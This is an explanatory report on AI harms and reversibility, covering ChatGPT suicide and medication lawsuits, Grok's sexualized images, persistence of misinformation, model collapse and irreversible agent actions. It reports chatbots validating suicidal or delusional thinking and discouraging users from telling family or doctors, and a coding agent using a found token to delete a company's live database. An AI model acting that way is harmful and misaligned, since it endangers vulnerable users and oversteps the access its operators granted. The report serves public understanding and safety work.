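Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months and that it had validated his thoughts and given him information about methods (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide*, 2025). Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says the complaint also alleges that GPT-4o discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its November 2025 response, it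 said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken its terms of use.

The Raines asked for mandatory age verification, parental controls, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). "The family wants this to never happen again to anybody else," their lawyer said. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Five weeks later it introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents when its systems detect signs of acute distress. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and restricting what it shows to those it estimates are minors, which is less than the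 age verification the family wanted because an estimate can be wrong.

Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) describes her as lonely and reports that she sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. Their complaint, as summarized in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), states that Amazon had told Wan it was eliminating her job, and that she worried her medication, lamotrigine, would make her less fluent in interviews. The parents allege that on 16 January GPT-4o started her on a plan to stop the drug completely in about 25 days. They also allege that it advised her not to tell her doctor and praised her for declining a blood test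 that would have measured the drug's level.

Wan died on or about 12 February, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to the complaint, the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). The claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death is still an allegation. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. Cara (2026) reports in *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds* that her family's lawyers see the death as what happens when companies "ship a product faster than they can control it".

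| Person | Main later change | Time from death to change | Lawsuit, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | About 21 months | Settled |
| Adam Raine | OpenAI adds parental controls, then age estimates | About 5½ months, then 9 months | Pending |
| Bowen Wan | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, for other reasons | About a day | Pending |

In the third row's case, a faster fix might have made little difference to the person harmed. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's removal on 29 January, the same day Wan saw her doctor and about halfway through the alleged plan. If OpenAI had removed the model immediately, she might have asked its successor and received better advice, or she might equally have continued with the plan she already had. Her doctor was better placed to intervene, but if the complaint is right, the chatbot had persuaded Wan not to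 tell the doctor.

### Do the new safeguards work?

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many people might need such safeguards. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These estimates don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because many people in distress will mention it to a chatbot if they are using one. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change considerably because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

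OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental health professionals to improve GPT-5's responses. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the rate rose from 27% to 92%.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI wrote the tests and graded the results partly with its own automated systems. Clinicians who reviewed answers for the company agreed on what a good answer was only 71 to 77% of the time. The updated model also still gave bad answers in 9% of the test conversations, which matters at this scale. If each of the 1.2 million people had one conversation a week as hard as those in the test, the update would have cut bad answers from 276,000 a week to 108,000. The true numbers are probably much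 lower, since OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

Safeguards can also improve a chatbot's answers without saving lives. To measure whether they save lives, researchers would have to compare what happened to similar users with and without the safeguards, and follow those users outside the chat. The only outcomes the public usually sees are the failures that reach a court.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced both parental controls and age estimates. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death in conversations about philosophy, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. If this is accurate, the safeguards failed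 at least once in the kind of case they were meant for, though one case can't show how often they fail. The case also points to a weakness of parental controls, which protect only children whose parents set them up; Habib's father said the family had never worried about ChatGPT.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors relies less on the model recognizing a crisis, and it should be more effective for the minors it reaches. But teenagers can lie about their age or move to another app. The ban also takes the service away from teenagers it was helping.

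### What the evidence shows about causes

Chat logs are the most detailed evidence in the lawsuits. They record what a user asked, what the chatbot answered and how the conversation changed over time, but they can't establish what the user would have done without the chatbot. A family's lawyers also choose which passages to quote in a complaint, and OpenAI objected that the Raines had quoted their son's conversations selectively. The full logs should help to settle that dispute, but they won't include everything that happened in his life outside the chats.

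The number of lawsuits also cannot establish that chatbots cause suicides. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025 would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have discussed it with ChatGPT beforehand. Stable national suicide rates would not rule out harm either. If ChatGPT raised the rate among its users by 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, spread over many countries, and nobody would notice them in the national totals.

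Doctors have begun to publish individual cases of psychosis among chatbot users. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had never been psychotic before, and in her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged this belief. But she also had a history of depression and anxiety, took a prescribed stimulant and had barely slept. This case makes it plausible that a chatbot can contribute to psychosis, but it doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed or how often this happens.

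Health records cover more people in less detail. Østergaard and colleagues (2026), at Aarhus University in Denmark, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worsening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because staff rarely asked about chatbots and many of the notes date from before chatbots became popular. It could also be lower, because a clinician may note that a patient's delusion involves ChatGPT without establishing that ChatGPT made it worse. People with psychosis have long built delusions around new technology, including radio and television, but chatbots differ from these in that they can reply to a patient and agree with the delusion.

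The best-known evidence that chatbots can also save lives comes from surveys. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them reported that it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. If even a few of these reports are accurate, a company that shut down every emotional conversation could also cause deaths. However, a survey can include people whom a chatbot helped to survive but not any who died because of one.

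Controlled trials come closest to testing cause and effect, but researchers have mostly used them to study milder effects. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. The people who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may simply talk to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. In another trial that year, people who used a chatbot called Therabot saw their symptoms of depression fall by about half on average, a much larger improvement than among people on a waiting list. But researchers built Therabot for therapy and monitored its messages, so the result is evidence that a chatbot can help, not that GPT-4o did. Exposing suicidal teenagers to a flattering chatbot in a trial would be unethical, so the strongest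 kind of evidence about these deaths will probably never exist.

The evidence makes it likely that chatbots have contributed to some people's delusions, and plausible that they have contributed to some deaths. It doesn't establish how many, or whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

### Illness that came first

Courts have to decide one person's case at a time, and defendants often point to an earlier illness. Wan's epilepsy could have killed her even while she was taking her medication. The US drug label that EconoTimes cites warns against stopping lamotrigine abruptly and calls for reducing the dose over at least two weeks. The alleged plan took longer than that, which OpenAI could use in its defence. But the label does not cover which patients can safely go without the drug, and doctors told reporters that the plan was unsafe and could trigger seizures. The level of the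 drug in Wan's blood after her death was far below the laboratory's stated range.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the uncertainties combine. Suppose that stopping the drug triples a patient's risk of dying suddenly over the following weeks. One in three such deaths would then have happened anyway, so the chance that stopping the drug caused a particular death is two thirds. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance the patient would have stopped in the same way without the chatbot. The chance that the chatbot made the difference is then 0.7 × 2/3, or about 47%, just short of "more likely than not", the usual standard of proof in civil cases. California courts ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so a jury wouldn't do this calculation, but it would still have to consider whether the chatbot led the patient to stop and whether stopping caused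 the death.

Illness is even more central to the claim by a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. He alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). A defendant can argue that the disorder caused the attempt, but under a long-standing rule of injury law, someone who wrongfully injures an unusually fragile person is liable even if a healthier person would have been unhurt. OpenAI's own figures also weaken this defence for events after October 2025. The company estimates that 560,000 of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, so it can hardly argue that such a user was unforeseeable.

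The argument from warnings has a similar problem. If ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that helps OpenAI against the charge that the model only encouraged him. But it also suggests that the system detected the danger many times without ending the conversation, which is the behaviour his parents wanted OpenAI to change.

### Who can still recover

Nothing reverses a death. For people who survive, the prospects vary a good deal, and some of them recover fully.

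*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. Treatment cleared both, he left hospital after three weeks, and he was still stable at a check-up two weeks later. His case was unusually simple because the poison had a known effect and the doctors could remove it.

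The woman who believed she was in contact with her brother also recovered after treatment with antipsychotic medication. About three months later, when she had stopped taking it and was sleeping badly, her delusions returned during further chatbot use and she was briefly readmitted to hospital. Her relapse suggests that patching a chatbot so it no longer agrees with delusions could still help people who have already been harmed. The patch would remove one possible trigger for another episode, though not the lack of sleep.

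A correction can also reach someone in the middle of a delusion. The New York Times reported in 2025 on Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, who spent three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He began to doubt it when he described the idea to Google's Gemini, which responded that it was almost certainly false. A corrected version of ChatGPT could also have raised that doubt, if he had believed it over the version that had praised him.

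Doctors don't yet have long-term studies of people whose psychosis involved a chatbot. Lally and colleagues (2017) combined 79 studies of first-episode psychosis in general and found that 58% of patients reached remission, while 38% met stricter criteria for recovery, which usually include a return to work or social life. Cases linked to chatbots may turn out better if some patients improve once the conversations stop, or worse if the chatbot delays treatment. Longer delays before treatment are associated with poorer outcomes, so early detection by a chatbot's developer could help patients more than a later apology.

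Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002) reviewed studies of people who had come to hospital after harming themselves and found that about 7% had died by suicide nine or more years later. Most of the others therefore had many years in which treatment and safer products could still help them.

Much less is known about dependence on a chatbot. A developer may end the dependence by making its model colder or withdrawing it, but this can also cause distress, as it did for many users of GPT-4o. Even someone who recovers completely may have lost a job or a marriage during the illness. Treatment also cannot reverse a death. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Each death is the subject of a lawsuit, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the one over his death while the one over hers continued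 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

Bereaved families are harmed too. Djelantik and colleagues (2020) estimated that about half of people bereaved by an unnatural death, such as a suicide or an accident, develop prolonged grief, which is severe and disabling. Therapy designed for prolonged grief often helps, so the families' grief may ease even though the death cannot be undone.

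### What damages can do

The Raine case is now part of a large group. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits against OpenAI to be coordinated so that the parties could share evidence and argue common legal questions once, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33. Swift (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, that the judge was only starting to plan the proceedings, which could take years.

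A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, families can rely on strict liability, which requires them to prove that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, they must prove that the company's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm.

If the plaintiffs win, money can help the people who survived more than it can help the relatives of those who died. It can pay for psychiatric treatment and replace lost wages, which may bring someone fairly close to their earlier life. When someone has died, California law lets a court compensate relatives for lost financial support and companionship, but not for their grief. Wan's parents also want punitive damages, which punish the defendant, and court-ordered changes to how ChatGPT gives medical advice. Both are meant to protect other people.

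Lawsuits can also uncover information. Families can demand internal documents and complete chat logs, and a trial would test that evidence in public. A confidential settlement usually pays a family sooner and spares them the trial, but other users learn little from it. State governments are under less pressure to settle quietly. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). States can generally seek penalties and changes to a product without having to prove that it caused a particular death.

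Collecting damages also depends on the company still having money when the case ends. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer under court supervision. A US bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and injured people usually get paid only after lenders whose loans are secured by its assets. So a family that wins after years in court may collect only part of the award.

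## Can harmful AI-made content be removed once it spreads?

AI output can also harm people who have never used the model that made it. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. X restricted the feature within about two weeks, but by then anyone could have saved the images and reposted them elsewhere.

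### The Grok images

Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that requests for sexualized images began in late December and rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

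Conger and colleagues at the New York Times estimated how many of the images were sexualized, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made a separate estimate. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH extrapolated from a total of 4.6 million images.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
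| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of anyone |
| Share of images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The estimates differ partly because the CCDH included men and children and used a broad definition that covered anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither estimate shows how many of the people depicted had consented, though many of the requests were plainly about strangers.

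The CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, which suggests about 23,000 in total. Because that count is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes them as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, because an image of a child in swimwear met the CCDH's definition but might not meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

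X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January (Engadget gives 9 January). On 14 January it said nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people in minimal attire appeared in around half of Grok's images on X in late December and in fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. The broader ban was barely in force by then, so the limit to paying users probably accounts for much of the drop.

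Grok's own app and website kept producing more explicit images than its X account did. Reuters also found that Grok would make sexualized images of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of sexualized deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) still public on Grok.com. A company should find it easiest to delete images from its own website. There seems to be no public count of how many of January's images X deleted, and nobody can count the copies that people saved.

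Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened one on 12 January. Three days later Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open. Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content by mid-October but had not issued a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Vergnolle reports that the European Commission's inquiry was also undecided in early December, and that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. A fine might make X more careful with its next feature, but it would not retrieve the images already shared.

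### Reports and hashes

Most removals happen through notice and takedown, in which someone finds an image and reports it, and the platform decides whether to delete it. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people whose intimate images had appeared online without their consent, and found that the reporting systems were hostile, opaque and ineffective.

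Platforms can remove content quickly when the law gives them a reason to. In a University of Michigan audit of X, researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images and then reported them (Hindi, 2026). X removed all 25 within about a day when they were reported as copyright violations, but after three weeks it had removed none of the other 25, which were reported under its policy on non-consensual nudity. Copyright rarely helps real victims, though, because they usually don't own the rights to a picture that somebody else made.

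Deleting one post doesn't stop people from uploading the image again, so platforms also use hashes, short codes computed from a file, to recognize copies. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, but a perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. PDQ, a perceptual hash Facebook published in 2019, shrinks an image to a small greyscale version and measures its broad patterns of light and dark. It records 256 of these measurements as ones or zeros, depending on whether each is above or below the median. Two unrelated images typically differ in about 128 of the 256 positions, and platforms commonly treat two images as the same if they differ in at most 31.

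StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, lets victims compute an image's hash on their own phone and send only that code, so no stranger has to see the picture. Participating platforms then compare the hash with the images on their services.

Hash matching works well against a copy that somebody has resized or compressed, but cropping or mirroring the image can change the hash enough to prevent a match. AI makes the problem worse because a user can ask for a new image of the same woman in a different pose, which will have a new hash. A researcher writing for Techdirt (2026) points out that victims may struggle to keep up, since they have to request each removal. Somebody with an open-weight image model can make more variants at home.

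Pictures sent in end-to-end encrypted chats also go undetected, because the app's servers can't read them. Any comparison with known images would have to happen on users' phones. Many people object to that because a government could use the same system to search for other material.

Some websites ignore removal requests. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For 22 others, a page had put a link to an undressing tool next to the member's biography or portrait. Most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites that aren't subject to the EU's strictest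 duties.

Shultz and colleagues also found search results for 26 members from websites that were already offline, for example because authorities had seized the domain. Someone who searches for one of these politicians may still see her name beside a pornographic title, even though the link no longer works. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines automatically remove every result from a seized domain.

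### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. To make a valid request, the victim must identify the image, state in good faith that it is non-consensual and give contact details. According to the National Law Review, the platform must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known copies. That wording doesn't clearly cover a new image made from the same photograph.

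The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal rule. It sent letters about the rule to 15 large companies, including X, Meta and TikTok, and warned 12 providers of undressing tools that they seemed to be breaking the law. A violation can cost $53,088. All the major platforms have set up a removal process, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), but advocates complain that they can't see how the platforms make decisions. In September, the FTC was still asking victims to come forward in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The agency does not appear to have brought a case against a platform yet.

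Prosecutors have moved faster. By mid-June the Justice Department had announced a first conviction and another criminal case and obtained a warrant to seize two domains, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026). Seizing a domain works even if the site's owner ignores complaints, but the owner may be able to reopen under another name.

None of this shows how often platforms meet the 48-hour deadline, and a popular post can get many views in that time. Suppose an image gets half of its remaining views each day. If the victim reports it after three days and the platform removes it two days later, it will already have had about 97% of its views. Removal may still matter a great deal to her, because the other 3% could include an employer or a new partner who looks her up years later. The researcher in Techdirt describes fear of such searches as one of the harms victims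 suffer.

### False beliefs after a correction

The Grok images could humiliate someone even if nobody believed they were real. When other AI-made content does harm because people believe it, a platform can delete the post or add a correction to it.

Corrections help, but people often keep relying on information they know to be false. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read that a warehouse had caught fire and that a closet there had contained paint and gas cylinders. A later message said that the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the fire. The effect was weaker when the correction supplied another cause, such as arson, which suggests that people prefer a false explanation to none.

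Misinformation can continue to influence people after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, a small influence remained after correction. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found a similar effect when participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing and received a warning that it was fake. Some who accepted the warning were still swayed by the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

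The evidence from ordinary fact-checking is more encouraging. Porter and Wood (2021) tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while the misinformation had increased them by less than 0.07. Most of the improvement was still detectable more than two weeks later.

But participants in an experiment all see the correction, whereas online it rarely reaches everyone who saw the fake. If it reaches a fifth of them and removes 80% of the false belief in that group, 84% of the original effect remains.

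A chatbot can persuade people more effectively than a single post because it can answer their objections. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. Among the participants they contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained.

Conversations about conspiracy theories can have more durable effects. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed in such a theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Costello and colleagues (2026) then tested whether GPT-4o could also increase belief among 2,724 people who were unsure about a theory. It was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, but a second conversation,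 in which the model corrected its false claims, undid the increase.

These results suggest that a second conversation can undo AI persuasion, but someone has to arrange that conversation, which patching the chatbot doesn't do. The experiments followed people for two months at most, so they didn't measure how much of the effect lasts for years.

### AI text in the shared record

False or careless AI text can also persist after its readers lose interest if it enters the sources that other people and models rely on. The marketing firm Graphite (2025) took 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI developers use for training, and ran them through an AI detector. By November 2024, about half of the new articles appeared to be mostly AI-written. The detector wrongly flagged about 4% of articles published before ChatGPT, which is far too few to explain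 the result.

Academic citations have the same problem. In January 2026 the detection company GPTZero reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted. A journal or conference can correct a paper, but people who cite it may not see the correction. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction, and only 5.4% of those passages mentioned the retraction.

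AI-made text that gets into training data could make later models worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The models first lost rare words and facts, then became incoherent. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was minor.

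Few developers would throw away all their human-written data, so the harshest version of this experiment is unrealistic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding to it. They worked out the result exactly for linear regression, a simple statistical model. Let *c* be the error of the first model, which learns only from real data. After *n* generations the errors are:

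Replacing: *c* · *n*

Adding: *c* · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

After ten generations, the error is 10*c* if each new batch of model output replaces the earlier data, but only about 1.55*c* if it is added to that data. With addition, the error never exceeds 1.65*c*, however many generations follow, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total and its mistakes matter less. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

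Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) are less optimistic, showing in *Strong Model Collapse* that in some settings even 1% of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. That matters for developers who want ever more data from the web. But developers can select or check model output before training on it, and distillation shows that a model can learn a great deal from another model's answers. They can therefore avoid the decline, though this takes work and will take more as AI text becomes harder to recognize.

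Developers can still use archives from before ChatGPT, which contain text written almost entirely by people. No record of events since 2022 is as clean, because later archives include AI-written text that nobody can filter out perfectly.

Readers may notice fewer AI-written articles than they would expect from the number published. Graphite found that only about 14% of the articles ranking in Google's search results were AI-written. The other AI articles remain online and in Common Crawl, where a developer's software may still collect them. Similarly, taking down an image can greatly reduce the number of people who see it, but seldom removes every copy.

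## Can actions taken by AI agents be reversed?

Images and text do harm when people see or believe them. AI agents can do harm more directly, because they use software tools to change files, run commands, move money or send messages. If an agent cancels the wrong hotel booking, the developer can patch the model so that it doesn't repeat the mistake, but the traveller still has no room until somebody books another one.

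### The agent's record and the outside world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the information an agent holds from the changes it has made to the outside world. The information is a record of instructions, notes and tool results. Because this record is only data, software can always cut it back to an earlier point. Software can reverse only some of the changes. Others, such as a delivered email, can't be undone even by a more capable model that plans better.

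Restoring an agent to an earlier state without undoing its actions can cause new errors. If an agent pays an invoice, crashes, and is restarted from a checkpoint saved before the payment, it has no record of paying and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk when an agent sends a request and gets no clear reply. Trying again may create a duplicate, so the agent should treat the outcome as unknown until the service confirms what happened. One system in that survey, ACRFence, logs irreversible effects so that a restored agent doesn't repeat them by mistake, but this works only if somebody has correctly identified which effects are irreversible.

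### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. (Some reports say "Friday 25 April", but the 25th was a Saturday, and the company's founder calls 23 April the day before the incident.)

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, says the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it also permitted deletions. A single command removed the live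 database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

The loss looked permanent because, as Crane understood it, Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself. The newest other copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

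PocketOS had some service back within about 30 hours of the deletion, but waited up to three days for its data. When Crane wrote his post, a little over 30 hours after the deletion, his clients were already working again from the old backup, with large gaps, and Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, and both details need these qualifications.

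Railway's head of solutions, Abdelwahab, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. The agent's command had marked the backups as deleted too, so they looked unavailable in the customer's dashboard. A customer who deleted a volume through that dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface the agent used carried out deletions immediately.

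PocketOS had no access to the off-site copy, so Crane couldn't reverse the deletion without Railway's help. Waghmare and Sufi would call such a case "hard to recover" because it depends on an outsider. The recovery also couldn't restore the time people lost on Saturday, and the recovered database ended on Friday, so somebody would have had to combine it with the bookings that the rental firms made over the weekend.

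Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a newspaper's claim that an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*, a Swedish television production. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. The backup system had also failed, and the editors could recut the season, repeating months of work, only because the raw footage had survived.

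### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: no effect on the outside world, exactly reversible, compensable and irreversible. The last three terms mean much the same as they do for harms, except that the agent restores the earlier state or compensates for the effect by taking another action.

The idea of a compensating action comes from databases. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long task made of smaller steps, each with its own compensating step. Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then finds that no rental car is available. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. If the airline keeps a cancellation fee, the traveller loses that money, so the flight booking was compensable but not exactly reversible.

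The table applies the four classes to six everyday actions.

| Action | Class | What could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | No effect | The agent later passes the contents to an outsider |
| Editing a file after saving a copy | Exactly reversible | A colleague has since edited the file or acted on it |
| Issuing a refund by mistake | Compensable | The customer refuses to pay again |
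| Sending an email | Compensable or irreversible | The recipient acts on it before a correction arrives |
| Publishing a secret | Irreversible | Changing a leaked password limits the damage, but readers still know the old one |
| Deleting data without a backup | Irreversible | It turns out that somebody else kept a copy |

Researchers disagree about how to classify sent emails. Zhai and colleagues count them as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not the disclosure of a patient's test results to a stranger. The stricter rule is safer for software that must classify an email before anyone knows how the recipient will react, though the software will then interrupt people over many harmless messages.

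Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that either have no effect or are exactly reversible. With one tool for each action in the table, the ratio would be 2/6, or about 33%. But the ratio doesn't account for how often an agent uses each tool. An agent that reads 1,000 files and sends one email rarely does anything it can't undo, even if half its tools are irreversible.

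### What the recovery tests found

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that connect agents to other software, with "hard to recover" as a fifth class.

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| Exactly restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are classed as irreversible and only 15% as exactly restorable. These draft ratings lean towards caution because a tool that can do several things normally gets the class of its most serious effect. They also don't account for how often agents use each tool.

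Waghmare and Sufi then tested recovery on artificial files and databases. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. In all four versions, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

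The same thing happened when an agent created a database table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state but also deleted the new row. This would have counted as a perfect recovery in a test that only compared the database with its earlier state. Recovery should therefore remove the mistake and preserve whatever people have done since, which becomes harder the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

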